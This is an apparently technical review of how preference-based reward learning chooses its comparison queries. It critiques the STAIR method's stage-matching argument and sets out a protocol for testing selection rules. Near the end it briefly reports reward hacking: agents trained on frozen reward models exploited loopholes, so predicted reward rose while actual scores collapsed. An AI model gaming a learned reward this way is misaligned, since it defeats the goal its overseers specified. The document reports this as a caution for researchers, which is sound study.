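The oracle compares reaching with pulling as easily as it compares two ways of pulling, so the matched questions must have produced these gains for some reason other than being easier to answer. Luan and colleagues argue that the agent needs fewer labels to find the best policy when comparisons stay within a stage, even with a perfect teacher.

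### Testing the parts of the method

To find out whether the learned distance is necessary, Luan and colleagues tried two simpler measures of stage. One used the time step of each state, and the other used the learned distance between each state and the start of its trajectory. Both place every state at a point on a line, so that a clip covers an interval. For two intervals $[l_1, u_1]$ and $[l_2, u_2]$, ordered so that $l_1 \le l_2$, they measured the match by

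$$\frac{u_1 - l_2}{u_2 - l_1}.$$

Clips covering steps 0 to 50 and 25 to 75 score 25/75, or 0.33. If the second clip instead covers steps 100 to 150, the score is −50/150, or −0.33, which is negative because there is a gap between the clips.

STAIR outperformed both alternatives. Luan and colleagues suggest that a single line is too simple to capture how clips relate to each other, and that four distances can describe more complicated relationships.

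The alternative with the learned distance may also have done worse because its formula gives odd results when one interval contains the other. Intervals of 0 to 100 and 25 to 50 score 75/50, or 1.5, which is higher than the score of 1 for two identical intervals. This can't happen with time steps, because all the clips are equally long, but it can happen with learned distances. The alternative also measures the distance from each state back to the start, a trip that the policy may never make. A fairer test of whether four distances are better than one line would correct both problems.

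Luan and colleagues also tested two flawed teachers. One gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The other mixed answers from a myopic teacher with answers from a teacher who was wrong 20 percent of the time. The table shows success rates in percent, with 5,000 labels for door-open and 10,000 for sweep-into:

| Task and teacher | STAIR | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-open, 10 percent errors | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 91 ± 7 | 63 ± 14 |
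| Door-open, mixed | 98.5 ± 1.4 | 89 ± 7 | 76 ± 13 |
| Sweep-into, 10 percent errors | 49 ± 15 | 30 ± 12 | 12 ± 6 |
| Sweep-into, mixed | 57 ± 11 | 30 ± 14 | 11 ± 9 |

STAIR kept its lead in all four cases. But on sweep-into, a 10 percent error rate reduced its success rate from 91 percent to 49 percent, so matching clips by stage offers only limited protection against wrong answers. PEBBLE scored slightly higher on door-open with errors (91 percent) than without them (86 percent), probably because the average of five runs can vary this much by chance.

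Neither teacher makes more mistakes when the clips come from different stages, although Luan and colleagues expect people to. A scripted teacher that guessed on such pairs would test their explanation more directly. If they are right, STAIR's lead over PEBBLE should grow with that teacher.

### Why it might help with walking

Luan and colleagues found that STAIR did better than PEBBLE on Walker-run, Quadruped-walk and Quadruped-run, even though walking and running have no obvious stages for it to match. It was only competitive with the other methods, including QPA.

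Luan and colleagues suggest that STAIR creates a curriculum, in which the agent learns easier skills before harder ones. A four-legged robot just learning to walk falls often, so the temporal distance between the states before and after a fall is short. STAIR would then favour comparisons between standing and falling, which teach stability. Once the robot rarely falls, the distance between these states grows, and STAIR would favour comparisons between different ways of walking.

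This is a conjecture, since Luan and colleagues didn't report how the selected questions changed during training. Counting the clips that contain a fall would be an easy test. The relearned distance might also help by steering questions away from behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, much as QPA does. One could separate the two explanations by adding STAIR's score to QPA and drawing all candidates from recent trajectories. If the score still improved learning, recency couldn't fully explain the benefit.

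### Whether people recognise the same stages

Luan and colleagues also had labellers watch pairs of two-second clips chosen by STAIR or PEBBLE and judge whether both clips showed the same stage. The labellers judged a larger share of STAIR's pairs to be matched. In one of PEBBLE's pairs, the arm was still closing the window in one clip, while the window was already closed in the other. In one of STAIR's pairs, both clips showed the arm closing the window, but in different ways.

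The researchers labelled the pairs themselves, 50 per task. They shuffled the pairs to hide which method had chosen each one, but they knew what result to expect and may sometimes have guessed the method. The sample is also small. If half of a method's pairs are truly matched, an estimate of that share from 50 labels is accurate only to within about 14 percentage points.

The labellers judged whether the clips were from the same stage, but not which clip was better, so the study doesn't show that people answer matched questions more accurately or more quickly. To test that, researchers would have to ask labellers who don't know the method to answer the preference questions, with the option to skip, and record their errors, skips and response times.

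## Why comparing within a stage can save labels, and where the argument fails

Luan and colleagues offer three propositions, a small labelling study and a simulation to explain why stage matching saves labels even with a perfect teacher. Stage matching does save labels compared with picking pairs at random, but much of that saving disappears when the pairs would otherwise be picked well. And if every comparison stayed within a stage, the agent might never learn to finish one stage and start the next.

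### The chain model

Luan and colleagues simplify a task to a chain of $n$ stages with $m$ possible actions in each. The agent takes one action per stage, collects its reward and moves to the next stage regardless of the action. The reward model is a table with one number for each of the $nm$ stage-action pairs. The teacher compares two entries per question and never makes a mistake. The best policy takes the highest-reward action in every stage, so only the order of the actions within each stage matters.

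Proposition 1 is meant to show that real tasks resemble such a chain. Luan and colleagues used it to derive a score of 0.66 from their time-step classifier. If the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, the average probability it gives to the true time step is at least the square of its accuracy. A stage is a block of time steps, so the stage containing the true step gets at least as much probability. This bound holds for any number of blocks, including one. With a single block, every task scores 1, so a high score is weak evidence that a task has several stages.

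### Recounting the orderings

Proposition 2 considers how many questions the learner needs in the worst case, when it must find the complete order of the actions in every stage. Each answer at best halves the number of possible orderings. A stage with $m$ actions has $m!$ orderings, so $n$ stages need at least $n \log_2(m!)$ questions if every question compares actions from the same stage. Luan and colleagues conclude that a conventional method, which may compare any two entries, needs many more questions.

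Their count is wrong, as the smallest case shows. Take two stages with two actions each, where $A_1$ is better than $A_2$ and $B_1$ is better than $B_2$. The four actions have 24 possible orderings, and six of them agree with both facts:

- $A_1 A_2 B_1 B_2$
- $A_1 B_1 A_2 B_2$
- $A_1 B_1 B_2 A_2$
- $B_1 A_1 A_2 B_2$
- $B_1 A_1 B_2 A_2$
- $B_1 B_2 A_1 A_2$

Luan and colleagues count only $n!$ orderings as correct. Here that is two, the first and last on the list, in which all the actions of one stage rank above all those of the other. Narrowing 24 orderings down to those two takes at least four questions. But any of the six orderings gives the right policy, and narrowing 24 down to six takes only two questions, $A_1$ against $A_2$ and $B_1$ against $B_2$. A conventional method can use both questions.

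In general, $(nm)!/(m!)^n$ orderings agree with the correct order within every stage. The minimum for the conventional method is therefore

$$\log_2 (nm)! - \log_2 \frac{(nm)!}{(m!)^n} = n\log_2(m!),$$

exactly the same as for the stage-aligned method. With 101 stages of five actions, both need about 698 questions. The original count would put the conventional method at about 3,280. Both methods can also do better than 698, because the agent only needs the best action in each stage. Finding the best of five takes four comparisons, or 404 for the whole chain.

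As worded, the proposition is technically correct, but it doesn't establish that a conventional method needs more queries. It gives the number of extra queries as $O(nm\log(nm))$, and big-O notation gives only an upper limit, so zero extra queries would satisfy it.

### Random pairs and preferred stages

Comparing within a stage can save labels because random pairs rarely compare two actions that the agent has to choose between. If a conventional method draws two different entries at random from a table of 101 stages and five actions, only four of the 504 possible second entries belong to the same stage as the first. On average, that is one pair in 126.

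The other 125 pairs may still be useful. If all the rewards are on a similar scale, an action that beats most of its opponents from other stages is probably good, so the learner can rank two actions in the same stage by how each does against those opponents. Proposition 3 covers the case where this fails, in which people like some stages so much more than others that any action in the better stage beats any action in the worse one. Luan and colleagues call this "stage reward bias". A cross-stage answer then reveals only which stage people prefer. Random selection wastes nearly all its questions, and the number it needs grows with the square of the number of stages instead of in proportion to it. For the 101-stage chain, collecting 698 within-stage comparisons at random would take about 88,000 questions.

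To test whether people have such a bias, Luan and colleagues compared one-second clips of expert policies on Meta-World tasks such as opening a window. They usually preferred the clip that started later. The evidence is thin, with only 20 labels per task, all from the researchers themselves. If the true share of preferences for the later clip were 80 percent, an estimate from 20 labels could be off by 18 points. The set-up also favoured later clips. The instructions described the target behaviour largely by its end state, such as a clearly open window, and later clips look more like that. Both clips also came from an expert policy, so there was little difference in skill to judge.

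In the simulated 101-stage chain, each action has a random reward between 0 and 10, and each stage adds a random bonus between 0 and a maximum that the researchers vary. With a maximum of 100, the bonuses of two random stages differ by more than 10 in 81 percent of cases, which is too much for the actions to affect the answer. With a maximum of 20, this happens in 25 percent of cases. Luan and colleagues found that the agent learned faster from stage-aligned questions than from random ones.

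This is unsurprising given how few same-stage comparisons the random method made. Each method used 200 questions in each of 100 rounds, or 20,000 in total. With the random method, about 158 of these compared two different actions from the same stage, which is fewer than two per stage. With the stage-aligned method, about 16,000 did, or 158 per stage, although the five actions in a stage form only ten different pairs.

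### Whether disagreement would find the same questions

Both the theory and the simulation compare stage-aligned questions with uniform selection. Most systems that select queries instead use disagreement or a similar measure. Selection by disagreement should come to avoid predictable cross-stage pairs, even without information about stages.

Suppose three reward models have been trained on enough labels to predict that people prefer pulling to reaching. For a cross-stage pair, their estimates of the reward gap are 4, 5 and 6, which give predicted probabilities of 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. For two ways of pulling, their estimates are −1, 0 and 1, which give 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. The variance of the predicted probabilities is about 800 times higher for the second pair, so the disagreement rule would choose it. The stronger the stage bias, the sooner the models' predictions converge on cross-stage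 pairs. The rule should therefore remove most of the waste in the same case where Proposition 3 predicts the largest saving.

By a rough calculation under the assumptions of Proposition 3, an ideal learner recovering the complete reward order would need at least 531 questions to sort the 101 stages and another 698 to sort the actions within them. The total of about 1,230 is less than twice the number the stage-aligned method needs, whereas random selection needs about 126 times as many questions as the stage-aligned method. A real ensemble is less efficient than an ideal learner, but it doesn't have to be very good to beat random selection here.

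The argument for stage matching is stronger when the bias is weak. The models may then disagree about whether a decent reach beats a decent pull, and the disagreement rule will keep selecting such comparisons, although in the chain the answers don't affect the policy. Sorting all 505 entries would take at least 3,812 questions, 5.5 times as many as the stage-aligned method needs. This gives a sound version of Proposition 2, in which stage matching needs fewer questions than a method that tries to learn the whole reward function, as choosing queries by disagreement roughly does. That fits with STAIR's lead over PEBBLE on the robot-arm tasks, where PEBBLE chose its queries by disagreement, but the benchmark can't confirm that this is the reason. Adding a disagreement rule to the simulation would be an easy way to test this explanation, since the reward model has only 505 numbers.

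### Nothing tells the agent to move on

In the chain, the agent advances no matter what it does. A real robot arm can stay in the reaching stage forever, and whether it leaves depends on how the rewards of the two stages compare, which within-stage questions can't determine.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two summed rewards affects the answer. Take any reward function that fits the labels and add a constant $c_k$ to the reward of every step in stage $k$:

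$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c_{k(s)}.$$

Suppose a constant $c_k$ is added to the reward for every step in stage $k$. If both clips in a query consist of $H$ steps from that stage, both reward sums rise by $Hc_k$ and the predicted answer stays the same. Within-stage labels therefore leave one constant per stage undetermined, however many labels there are.

In a made-up example, an arm needs 20 steps to reach a window handle. It can then grasp the handle and pull, or circle next to it without grasping. Grasping takes no time, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The last column subtracts 5 from every step of pulling.

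| | True reward | Equally consistent with within-stage labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching, per step | 2 | 2 |
| Circling, per step | 1 | 1 |
| Pulling steadily, per step | 4 | −1 |
| Pulling in jerks, per step | 3 | −2 |
| Approach, then pull steadily for 80 steps | 360 | −40 |
| Approach, then circle for 80 steps | 120 | 120 |

Both reward functions rank approaching above circling and steady pulling above jerky pulling, by the same margins. But an agent trained on the second will circle next to the handle until the episode ends. This happens whenever the free constants lower the reward for pulling by more than 3 relative to the reward for reaching.

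*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity in a learned reward as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result, such as the same optimal policies. Ambiguity in the stage constants is harmless in the chain model, because every policy spends one step in each stage and so collects the same constants. In the window example, the policy decides how long each stage lasts, so different constants can lead to different optimal policies. Both the model behind the three propositions and the simulation exclude this problem by construction.

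Reward models for language models have the same gap, but it doesn't cause the same problem. People usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to that prompt wouldn't change the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues explain, many methods treat prompts as independent. The language model doesn't choose its next prompt, so it can't increase its reward by steering towards prompts with a high constant.

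Potential shaping is a known way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. It gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Setting the potential to 0 during reaching and 500 during pulling, with $\gamma = 0.99$, subtracts 5 from every step of pulling, as in the table. But it also adds 495 to the step on which the arm grasps the handle, which offsets all the later subtractions. Training on within-stage comparisons does not push a reward model to add that bonus.

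### Linking the stages

Statisticians have studied this problem since at least 1957, when Ford published a condition that Hunter (2004) restates in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. If no item in one group has been compared with any item in another, the data provide no basis for rating items in one group against items in the other. The same problem arises when ranking teams from two sports leagues that never play each other.

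A single comparison between the groups connects them only weakly. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the accuracy of the estimated scores depends on which pairs people compare. One case is the barbell, two equal groups with every possible comparison inside each group and a single pair between them. For a given total squared error, the number of labels the barbell needs grows at least with the cube of the number of items, but only with the square if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly. In their simulations, the barbell was among the designs with the largest errors.

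The reason is that the link gets so few of the labels. A barbell with 100 items has 2,451 pairs, and only one of them connects the two groups. If 5,000 labels are spread evenly, about two of them determine how the groups compare, and an error there shifts the scores of every item in one group relative to the other.

Collecting more labels on the links would fix this, and it wouldn't take many. If two clips from different stages are evenly matched, 16 independent answers about them are enough to estimate the gap between their summed rewards with a standard error of 0.5. A few dozen such questions per stage boundary would be a small part of the 5,000 labels that STAIR uses for opening a door. A neural reward model doesn't have a separate score for each clip, so it may generalise from one stage to another and learn sensible constants without the extra labels. But if an input such as "the gripper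 is holding the handle" has the same value in both clips of every query, the labels can't determine its weight.

If stage bias is so strong that the clip from the later stage always wins, the labels on links show that the later stage is better but put no upper limit on how much better. Hunter notes that the Bradley-Terry model has no best fit when one group wins every comparison with the other, because raising the winners' scores always makes the data more probable. The labels are enough for the decision to move on, but a greatly inflated gap could make the agent rush, since a careless reach that saves one step would look worthwhile. PEBBLE and STAIR limit the gap by keeping each model's predicted reward between −1 and 1.

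Linking stages through shared opponents also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula being roughly right. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) contrasts this formula with models that assume much less about how people choose. In one of these, the probability that the better item wins doesn't depend on how much better it is. If two clips each beat a third 75 percent of the time, then under that model the results don't show which of the two is better. Connecting all the items through comparisons then isn't enough to recover the true order, even with unlimited labels. So it is safer to compare clips from neighbouring stages in many combinations than to depend on one chain of links.

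### Why STAIR mostly escapes the problem

STAIR can still select a cross-stage pair if the reward models disagree about it enough. They should disagree when the stage constants are undetermined, because each model starts from different random weights and may learn different constants. If three models estimate the gap between a reach and a pull as −5, 0 and 5, their predictions are 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. The variance is 0.16, which is close to the maximum and high enough for the pair to outrank many well-matched pairs. The disagreement term therefore tends to restore the comparisons between stages that the stage term would remove, unless all the models happen to learn the same wrong constant.

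Clips that cross a boundary also link the stages. In the window example, a 50-step clip that starts at step 0 contains 20 steps of approaching and 30 of pulling, and one that starts at step 10 contains 10 and 40. Their true total rewards are 160 and 180, so a teacher who adds up rewards prefers the later clip. With 5 subtracted from each step of pulling, the totals become 10 and −20, and the reward model predicts a preference for the earlier clip. A single label on this pair would be strong evidence against the bad constant. Clips that cross the boundary are common, since 20 of the 51 possible starting points in a 100-step episode produce one.

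Shorter clips cross fewer stage boundaries, which makes their stages easier to match but leaves fewer links between stages. A designer who shortens the clips, or who gives stage matching more weight, should reserve some questions for pairs of clips from different stages.

The benchmark results suggest that STAIR already has enough links. Its simulated teacher adds up rewards, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so the objection applies in full. Even so, the agent learned to complete most of the robot-arm tasks almost every time, whereas an agent that circled next to the handle would have failed them.

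### If people judge decisions rather than outcomes

The argument so far assumes that a teacher prefers the clip with the higher total reward, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt that people judge this way in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a teacher who adds up rewards has no preference, but most people would choose the first.

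Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with the lower regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. If $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from state $s$, and the environment has no randomness, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. If the answer depends on regret through the same logistic formula, the teacher prefers the first clip 98 percent of the time. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from crowdworkers in a grid-world delivery task and found that regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. It also led to policies that matched people's interests better.

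Regret changes the meaning of a cross-stage answer. These are the totals for ten-step clips in the window example:

| Clip | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 20 | 0 |
| Circling | 10 | 30 |
| Pulling steadily | 40 | 0 |
| Pulling in jerks | 30 | 10 |

Circling has a regret of 3 per step because each step earns 1 and takes the place of a step of steady pulling, which would earn 4. A teacher who adds up rewards prefers jerky pulling to a good approach, while one who judges by regret prefers the approach. The first teacher also prefers steady pulling to a good approach, while the second has no preference between them. The second teacher's cross-stage answers therefore reveal which clip shows better work for its stage rather than which stage is worth more, so stage reward bias disappears.

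Within-stage answers become more informative in return when the teacher judges by regret. If the arm is next to the handle, such a teacher strongly prefers grasping to circling, because grasping leads to the rewards for pulling. The agent can therefore learn to move on to the next stage from a comparison of two segments that start in the same state of the reaching stage.

Whether the agent benefits depends on how the system uses the answers. Most systems would treat them as judgements of partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that the reward model then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret. This advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. An agent that uses the exact advantage as its reward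 still finds the best policy, because taking the best action in each state loses nothing now or later.

But within-stage labels don't determine where each stage's zero lies. Approaching and circling might come out at 0 and −3, as they should, while steady and jerky pulling come out at −4 and −5 instead of 0 and −1. An agent that adds up these numbers would circle rather than pull. The simplest remedy is for the agent to take the action with the highest learned value in each state instead. A constant added to every value in a stage then makes no difference, so within-stage labels are enough. This always works in the chain model, but in a real task it works only if people do judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, their answers leave out future rewards, and an agent that looks only one step ahead ignores those rewards too.

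Knox and colleagues saw the same failure in small grid worlds with synthetic teachers who judged by regret. In tasks that can end early, an agent that treats the learned values as rewards never finishes if the values around some loop add up to a positive total, and it hurries to finish if every loop's total is negative. They compared this agent with one that took the highest-valued action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the highest loop total predicted which did better in 73 of those.

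Their partial remedy resembles linking two stages. They extended some clips past the end of the episode with zero-reward steps, so that the labels also compared ordinary behaviour with having finished. This moved the value of the best action in each state closer to 0.

It is uncertain which kind of answer a robot-arm teacher would give. In Luan and colleagues' labelling study, people preferred later clips. Regret doesn't explain this well, because expert clips should all have a regret near zero whenever they start. But the instructions asked which clip did better at achieving the objective, which encourages people to judge outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they choose. A designer could therefore ask which clip leaves the task closer to completion if cross-stage questions are meant to link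 the stages, or which clip shows its own part of the task done better if they are meant to measure skill.

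## Checking whether careful selection helps on a given task

Most of the new selection rules come as part of a complete method that differs from other methods in several ways. Researchers therefore have to run the same system twice, once with the rule and once with random pairs, to find out what the choice of questions contributes. Published comparisons of this kind have conflicting results, which seem to depend on the task, the label budget and the algorithm that trains the policy.

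### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran the comparison on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 oracle labels and five runs per task, and on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs. The first variant kept the three reward models but picked queries at random. The second used a single reward model and also picked queries at random, because the selection rule depends on how much several models' predictions differ. Comparing the full system with the first variant isolates the effect of the selection rule, while comparing it with the second would also include the benefit of averaging three models.

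Selecting segments by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. The paper shows the results as learning curves, and its text doesn't identify those tasks or give the size of the losses. With three or five runs per curve, a loss on one task could be due to chance, but losses on several make it unlikely that this method greatly improves performance on every task.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to random queries in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 labels, starting from human demonstrations. They explain that selecting queries by ensemble uncertainty had not improved on uniform selection and had slowed updates to the reward model. They give no figures, and the remark may refer to the earlier Atari experiments rather than new ones. The two papers also share three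 authors, so they are hardly independent evidence.

Their other results show that human time can achieve more when some of it goes to demonstrations, which typically halved the time people had to spend for the same level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from preferences alone. If an agent never does anything good, the pool contains no good clips for a selection rule to find. Comparing rules on such a game would show no difference between them, whatever their merits.

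### Six rules on one walking task

The most careful comparison is in B-Pref. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk, choosing queries at random, by disagreement, by entropy, by coverage, or by one of two hybrids that filter by disagreement or entropy and then spread the batch out. They ran each selection rule ten times with 1,000 queries and ten times with 2,000, collecting the labels in ten rounds, 30,000 steps apart.

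The scores are interquartile means, which drop the best and worst quarter of the runs and average the rest. Disagreement and entropy scored higher than all the other rules. Coverage did no better than random queries. The hybrids did worse than the two plain uncertainty rules, so spreading the batch out did more harm than good on this task. Variety within a batch did help when the reward had a few known features. The crude distance measure for 50-step clips may explain the difference.

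The disagreement and entropy rules performed best even though the teacher that declares ties called more of their pairs equal. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information even when the answer is a tie. The ties themselves may also have helped, since agents on the Quadruped learned more from the teachers that declared ties or skipped queries than from the oracle. The oracle must choose a winner even when the two segments' total rewards are nearly equal, and that label pushes the predicted rewards apart, while a tie pulls them together. If ties do help, the advantage of the uncertainty rules may shrink with a teacher who guesses on close pairs.

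The comparison covers a single task and may have slightly favoured disagreement-based selection. Lee and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each environment, and their main benchmark used disagreement throughout. If they kept those settings when comparing selection rules, they tested random selection with settings tuned for disagreement-based selection.

### Datasets on which any reward will do

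A comparison can also fail because the agent does equally well with any reward. Shin and colleagues checked 17 datasets of recorded behaviour by replacing every reward with zero, or with the average reward in the dataset, and training an agent on the result. Let $G$ be the score with the true reward, and let $B$ and $W$ be the best and worst of three uninformed scores: zero reward, average reward and a policy that acts at random. The loss from not knowing the reward is then

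$$\frac{\max(G - B,\ 0)}{G - W}.$$

They kept the datasets with a loss of at least 20 percent, which left five. The table shows three that passed and two that failed:

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| Traffic merging | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 11.0 | -49.4 | -48.3 | -285.8 | 20% |
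| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | -286 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |

The training algorithm explains much of this. Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recorded actions but weights each one by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is how much better the results were after the action than expected and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, $A$ is always zero and every weight is 1, so the algorithm copies the data and performs skilfully if the recorded behaviour was skilled.

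An agent can learn even from a constant reward. When episodes end early after a fall, a constant positive reward adds up to more if the agent doesn't fall, so it learns to stay upright without any labels. Christiano and colleagues prevented this in their robot tasks by replacing early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

A dataset that cannot show the benefit of a better reward model with one algorithm may show it with another. On a HalfCheetah dataset recorded while an agent was still learning, advantage-weighted regression scored only 5 percent lower without the true reward. With conservative Q-learning, another algorithm for recorded data, the score fell from 5,603 to at most 1,145. In the medium maze, a third algorithm scored 19 even with the true reward, below a random policy's 45, so it could not have shown the benefit of a better reward model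 either.

On the five datasets that passed, disagreement beat random queries on all but traffic merging, although the paper's discussion counts a win on all five. Shin and colleagues also report interquartile means for four of the tasks, which with three runs per task give the middle run four times the weight of each of the others:

| Task | Lead of disagreement, mean | Lead of disagreement, interquartile mean |
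|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 15 | 7 |
| Medium maze | 15 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 18 | 2 |
| Kitchen robot | 25 | 63 |

Disagreement's higher mean in the mazes comes largely from a bad run with random queries, and its higher mean on HalfCheetah from an unusually good run with disagreement. Avoiding occasional bad runs would be a benefit, but three runs are too few to tell whether disagreement does this. When the policy algorithm was conservative Q-learning, the order reversed in both mazes, with random queries beating disagreement by 87 to 55 and by 41 to 33.

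Disagreement queries look better when judged by the accuracy of the reward models. After ten rounds, models trained on these queries ranked more unseen pairs correctly on all six tasks that Shin and colleagues checked, for example 78 percent against 69 in the medium maze. But a more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better agent. On traffic merging, the models trained on disagreement queries ranked 88 percent of pairs correctly against 84, yet the agent did worse.

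Shin and colleagues also asked six people to label 100 pairs each in the medium maze, then trained agents on 15 answers picked at random or by disagreement. Agents trained on random picks scored about 120, compared with 135 for the true reward, and those trained on picks by disagreement averaged about 2 points lower than random. When the 15 answers were picked from all 600 pooled together, the two rules did equally well. A likely reason is that random queries already did well in this maze and left little to gain. Shin and colleagues think instead that the pools were too small for the disagreement rule to work well. That seems less likely, because 100 pairs for 15 questions is nearly seven candidates per question, not far from the usual ten, and the pooled data offered 40. Gleave and Irving, with text summaries, and Zhou and Biyik, with crowdworkers, also found no benefit from carefully selected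 queries when the labels came from people.

### Which pairs to show, and how much of the behaviour

*LEMUR* tests the selection rule and clip length on a simulated cheetah with two teachers, one who wants speed and one who wants little effort. The agent learns a separate reward model for each teacher. An entropy rule that chose queries from a pool ten times the batch size stayed ahead of random queries by only a small margin over five runs.

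Clip length had a larger effect. With 300 queries per teacher, agents trained on clips of 1 or 35 steps learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps. Those trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. *LEMUR* concludes that how much behaviour a query covers matters much more than which clips it shows.

That comparison is somewhat lopsided, because going from 1 step to 50 is a far bigger change than picking the top tenth of a pool, and a scripted teacher spends no extra time on longer clips. *LEMUR*'s algorithm also draws its queries from the exploration phase before training, so the entropy rule never chose among clips of the agent as it improved. Still, clip length is easy to change, and it makes sense to choose it before comparing selection rules.

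*RENEW* (2026) offers a reason why selection helps in some runs and not in others. It uses preferences to train a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. When training starts from an existing model, that model is uncertain mostly where its earlier data were thin, so a selection rule can focus queries there. A model trained from scratch is about equally uncertain everywhere, so selection has little advantage over random choice.

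Reward models for robot tasks usually start from scratch, so by this argument selection should help least in the first rounds. A small experiment on HalfCheetah by Shin and colleagues fits this. They varied how many random labels the system collected before it began choosing queries. With 50, choosing by disagreement scored 42 and choosing at random scored 34. The lead was smaller with 25, which they think is too few to train a useful ensemble, and with 100, which may be enough without any selection. But Gleave and Irving's ensembles started from an existing model and gained nothing, so starting from one doesn't guarantee success.

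### A test for a new task

Even within one method, the contribution of the queries varies by task. When Ni and colleagues tested the two parts of SENIOR separately, the selection rule did most of the work on a door-locking task, while the exploration bonus did well on a handle-pressing task. A designer with a new task therefore has to test the rule on that task, or on a simulation close to it:

1. Train one agent on the true reward and one on a constant reward, using the algorithm intended for the final system. If their scores are close, the task can't distinguish between selection rules. Remove early episode endings first.
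2. Find a label budget at which random queries work only partly. On the door-opening task in the STAIR experiments, PEBBLE succeeded 93 percent of the time with 10,000 labels, which left almost no room for a better rule.
3. Change nothing but the rule. Both arms need the same number of reward models, clip length, feedback schedule and way of drawing the pool. They also need the same number of training updates. In *RENEW*, a fixed budget of 10,000 labels allowed 156 updates with one setting and 22 with another, so the random baseline used matching batch sizes.
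4. Count the questions shown as well as the answers received. Wu and colleagues asked 40 questions every 10,000 steps and did not replace the ones that the teacher declined, so each refusal used up part of the budget.
5. After each round, draw a few hundred random pairs from the latest trajectories, keep them out of training, and record how many the reward model ranks correctly.
6. Record the final return under the true reward over enough runs.
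7. Repeat the comparison with teachers who make different kinds of errors, and then with people who did not design the method.

A good selection rule can appear to lower the reward model's accuracy, because it leads to a better agent, whose clips are more alike and so harder to rank. Testing each arm's reward model on both arms' clips avoids this. It also helps to compare the learned and true rewards over longer stretches of behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues plotted one against the other over 25 steps and over 1,000. On Q*bert, the model trained on human answers missed fine differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but followed the score well over 1,000.

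It is also useful to plot the learned return next to the true return. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward models. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of old pairs would not have revealed this.

### How many runs, and which teachers

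The number of runs determines how small a difference the test can detect. The table is calculated for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, assuming two arms with equal, roughly normal variation. The last column uses a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, taken from PEBBLE's results on door-opening with 500 labels.

| Runs per arm | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | On the door task |
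|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 55 points |
| 5 | 2.0 | 36 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 24 points |
| 17 | 1.0 | 18 points |
| 64 | 0.5 | 9 points |

Five runs, the most common number in this literature, are enough to reliably detect only very large effects. Ten runs, as in B-Pref, are a sensible minimum. The interquartile mean keeps one outlier from deciding the result, but if a selection rule collapses in two runs out of ten, it also excludes both failures. The number of failed runs should therefore be reported too.

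B-Pref's six teachers are a good start for varying the errors, but its mistaken teacher errs equally often on easy and hard pairs. The simulated teacher that Wu and colleagues built for SPEAR is more realistic. Its refusal and error rates follow smooth curves fitted to those of vision-language models, with the gap in true return as a stand-in for difficulty. A few hundred human answers, spread over small and large gaps, would be enough to fit similar, rough curves for people, and a simulated teacher based on them could then answer thousands of queries.

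Before training an agent on human labels, an experimenter can run a shorter test to see whether people can answer the questions a selection rule chooses. The experimenter mixes pairs from two rules in random order, hides which rule chose each pair, and records skips, errors and answer times. Distinguishing a skip rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent takes about 390 pairs per rule, or less than an hour of labelling for both rules at four seconds per pair. Full training with five runs per rule and 700 labels per run would take nearly eight hours of labelling and could still miss a moderate difference between the rules.

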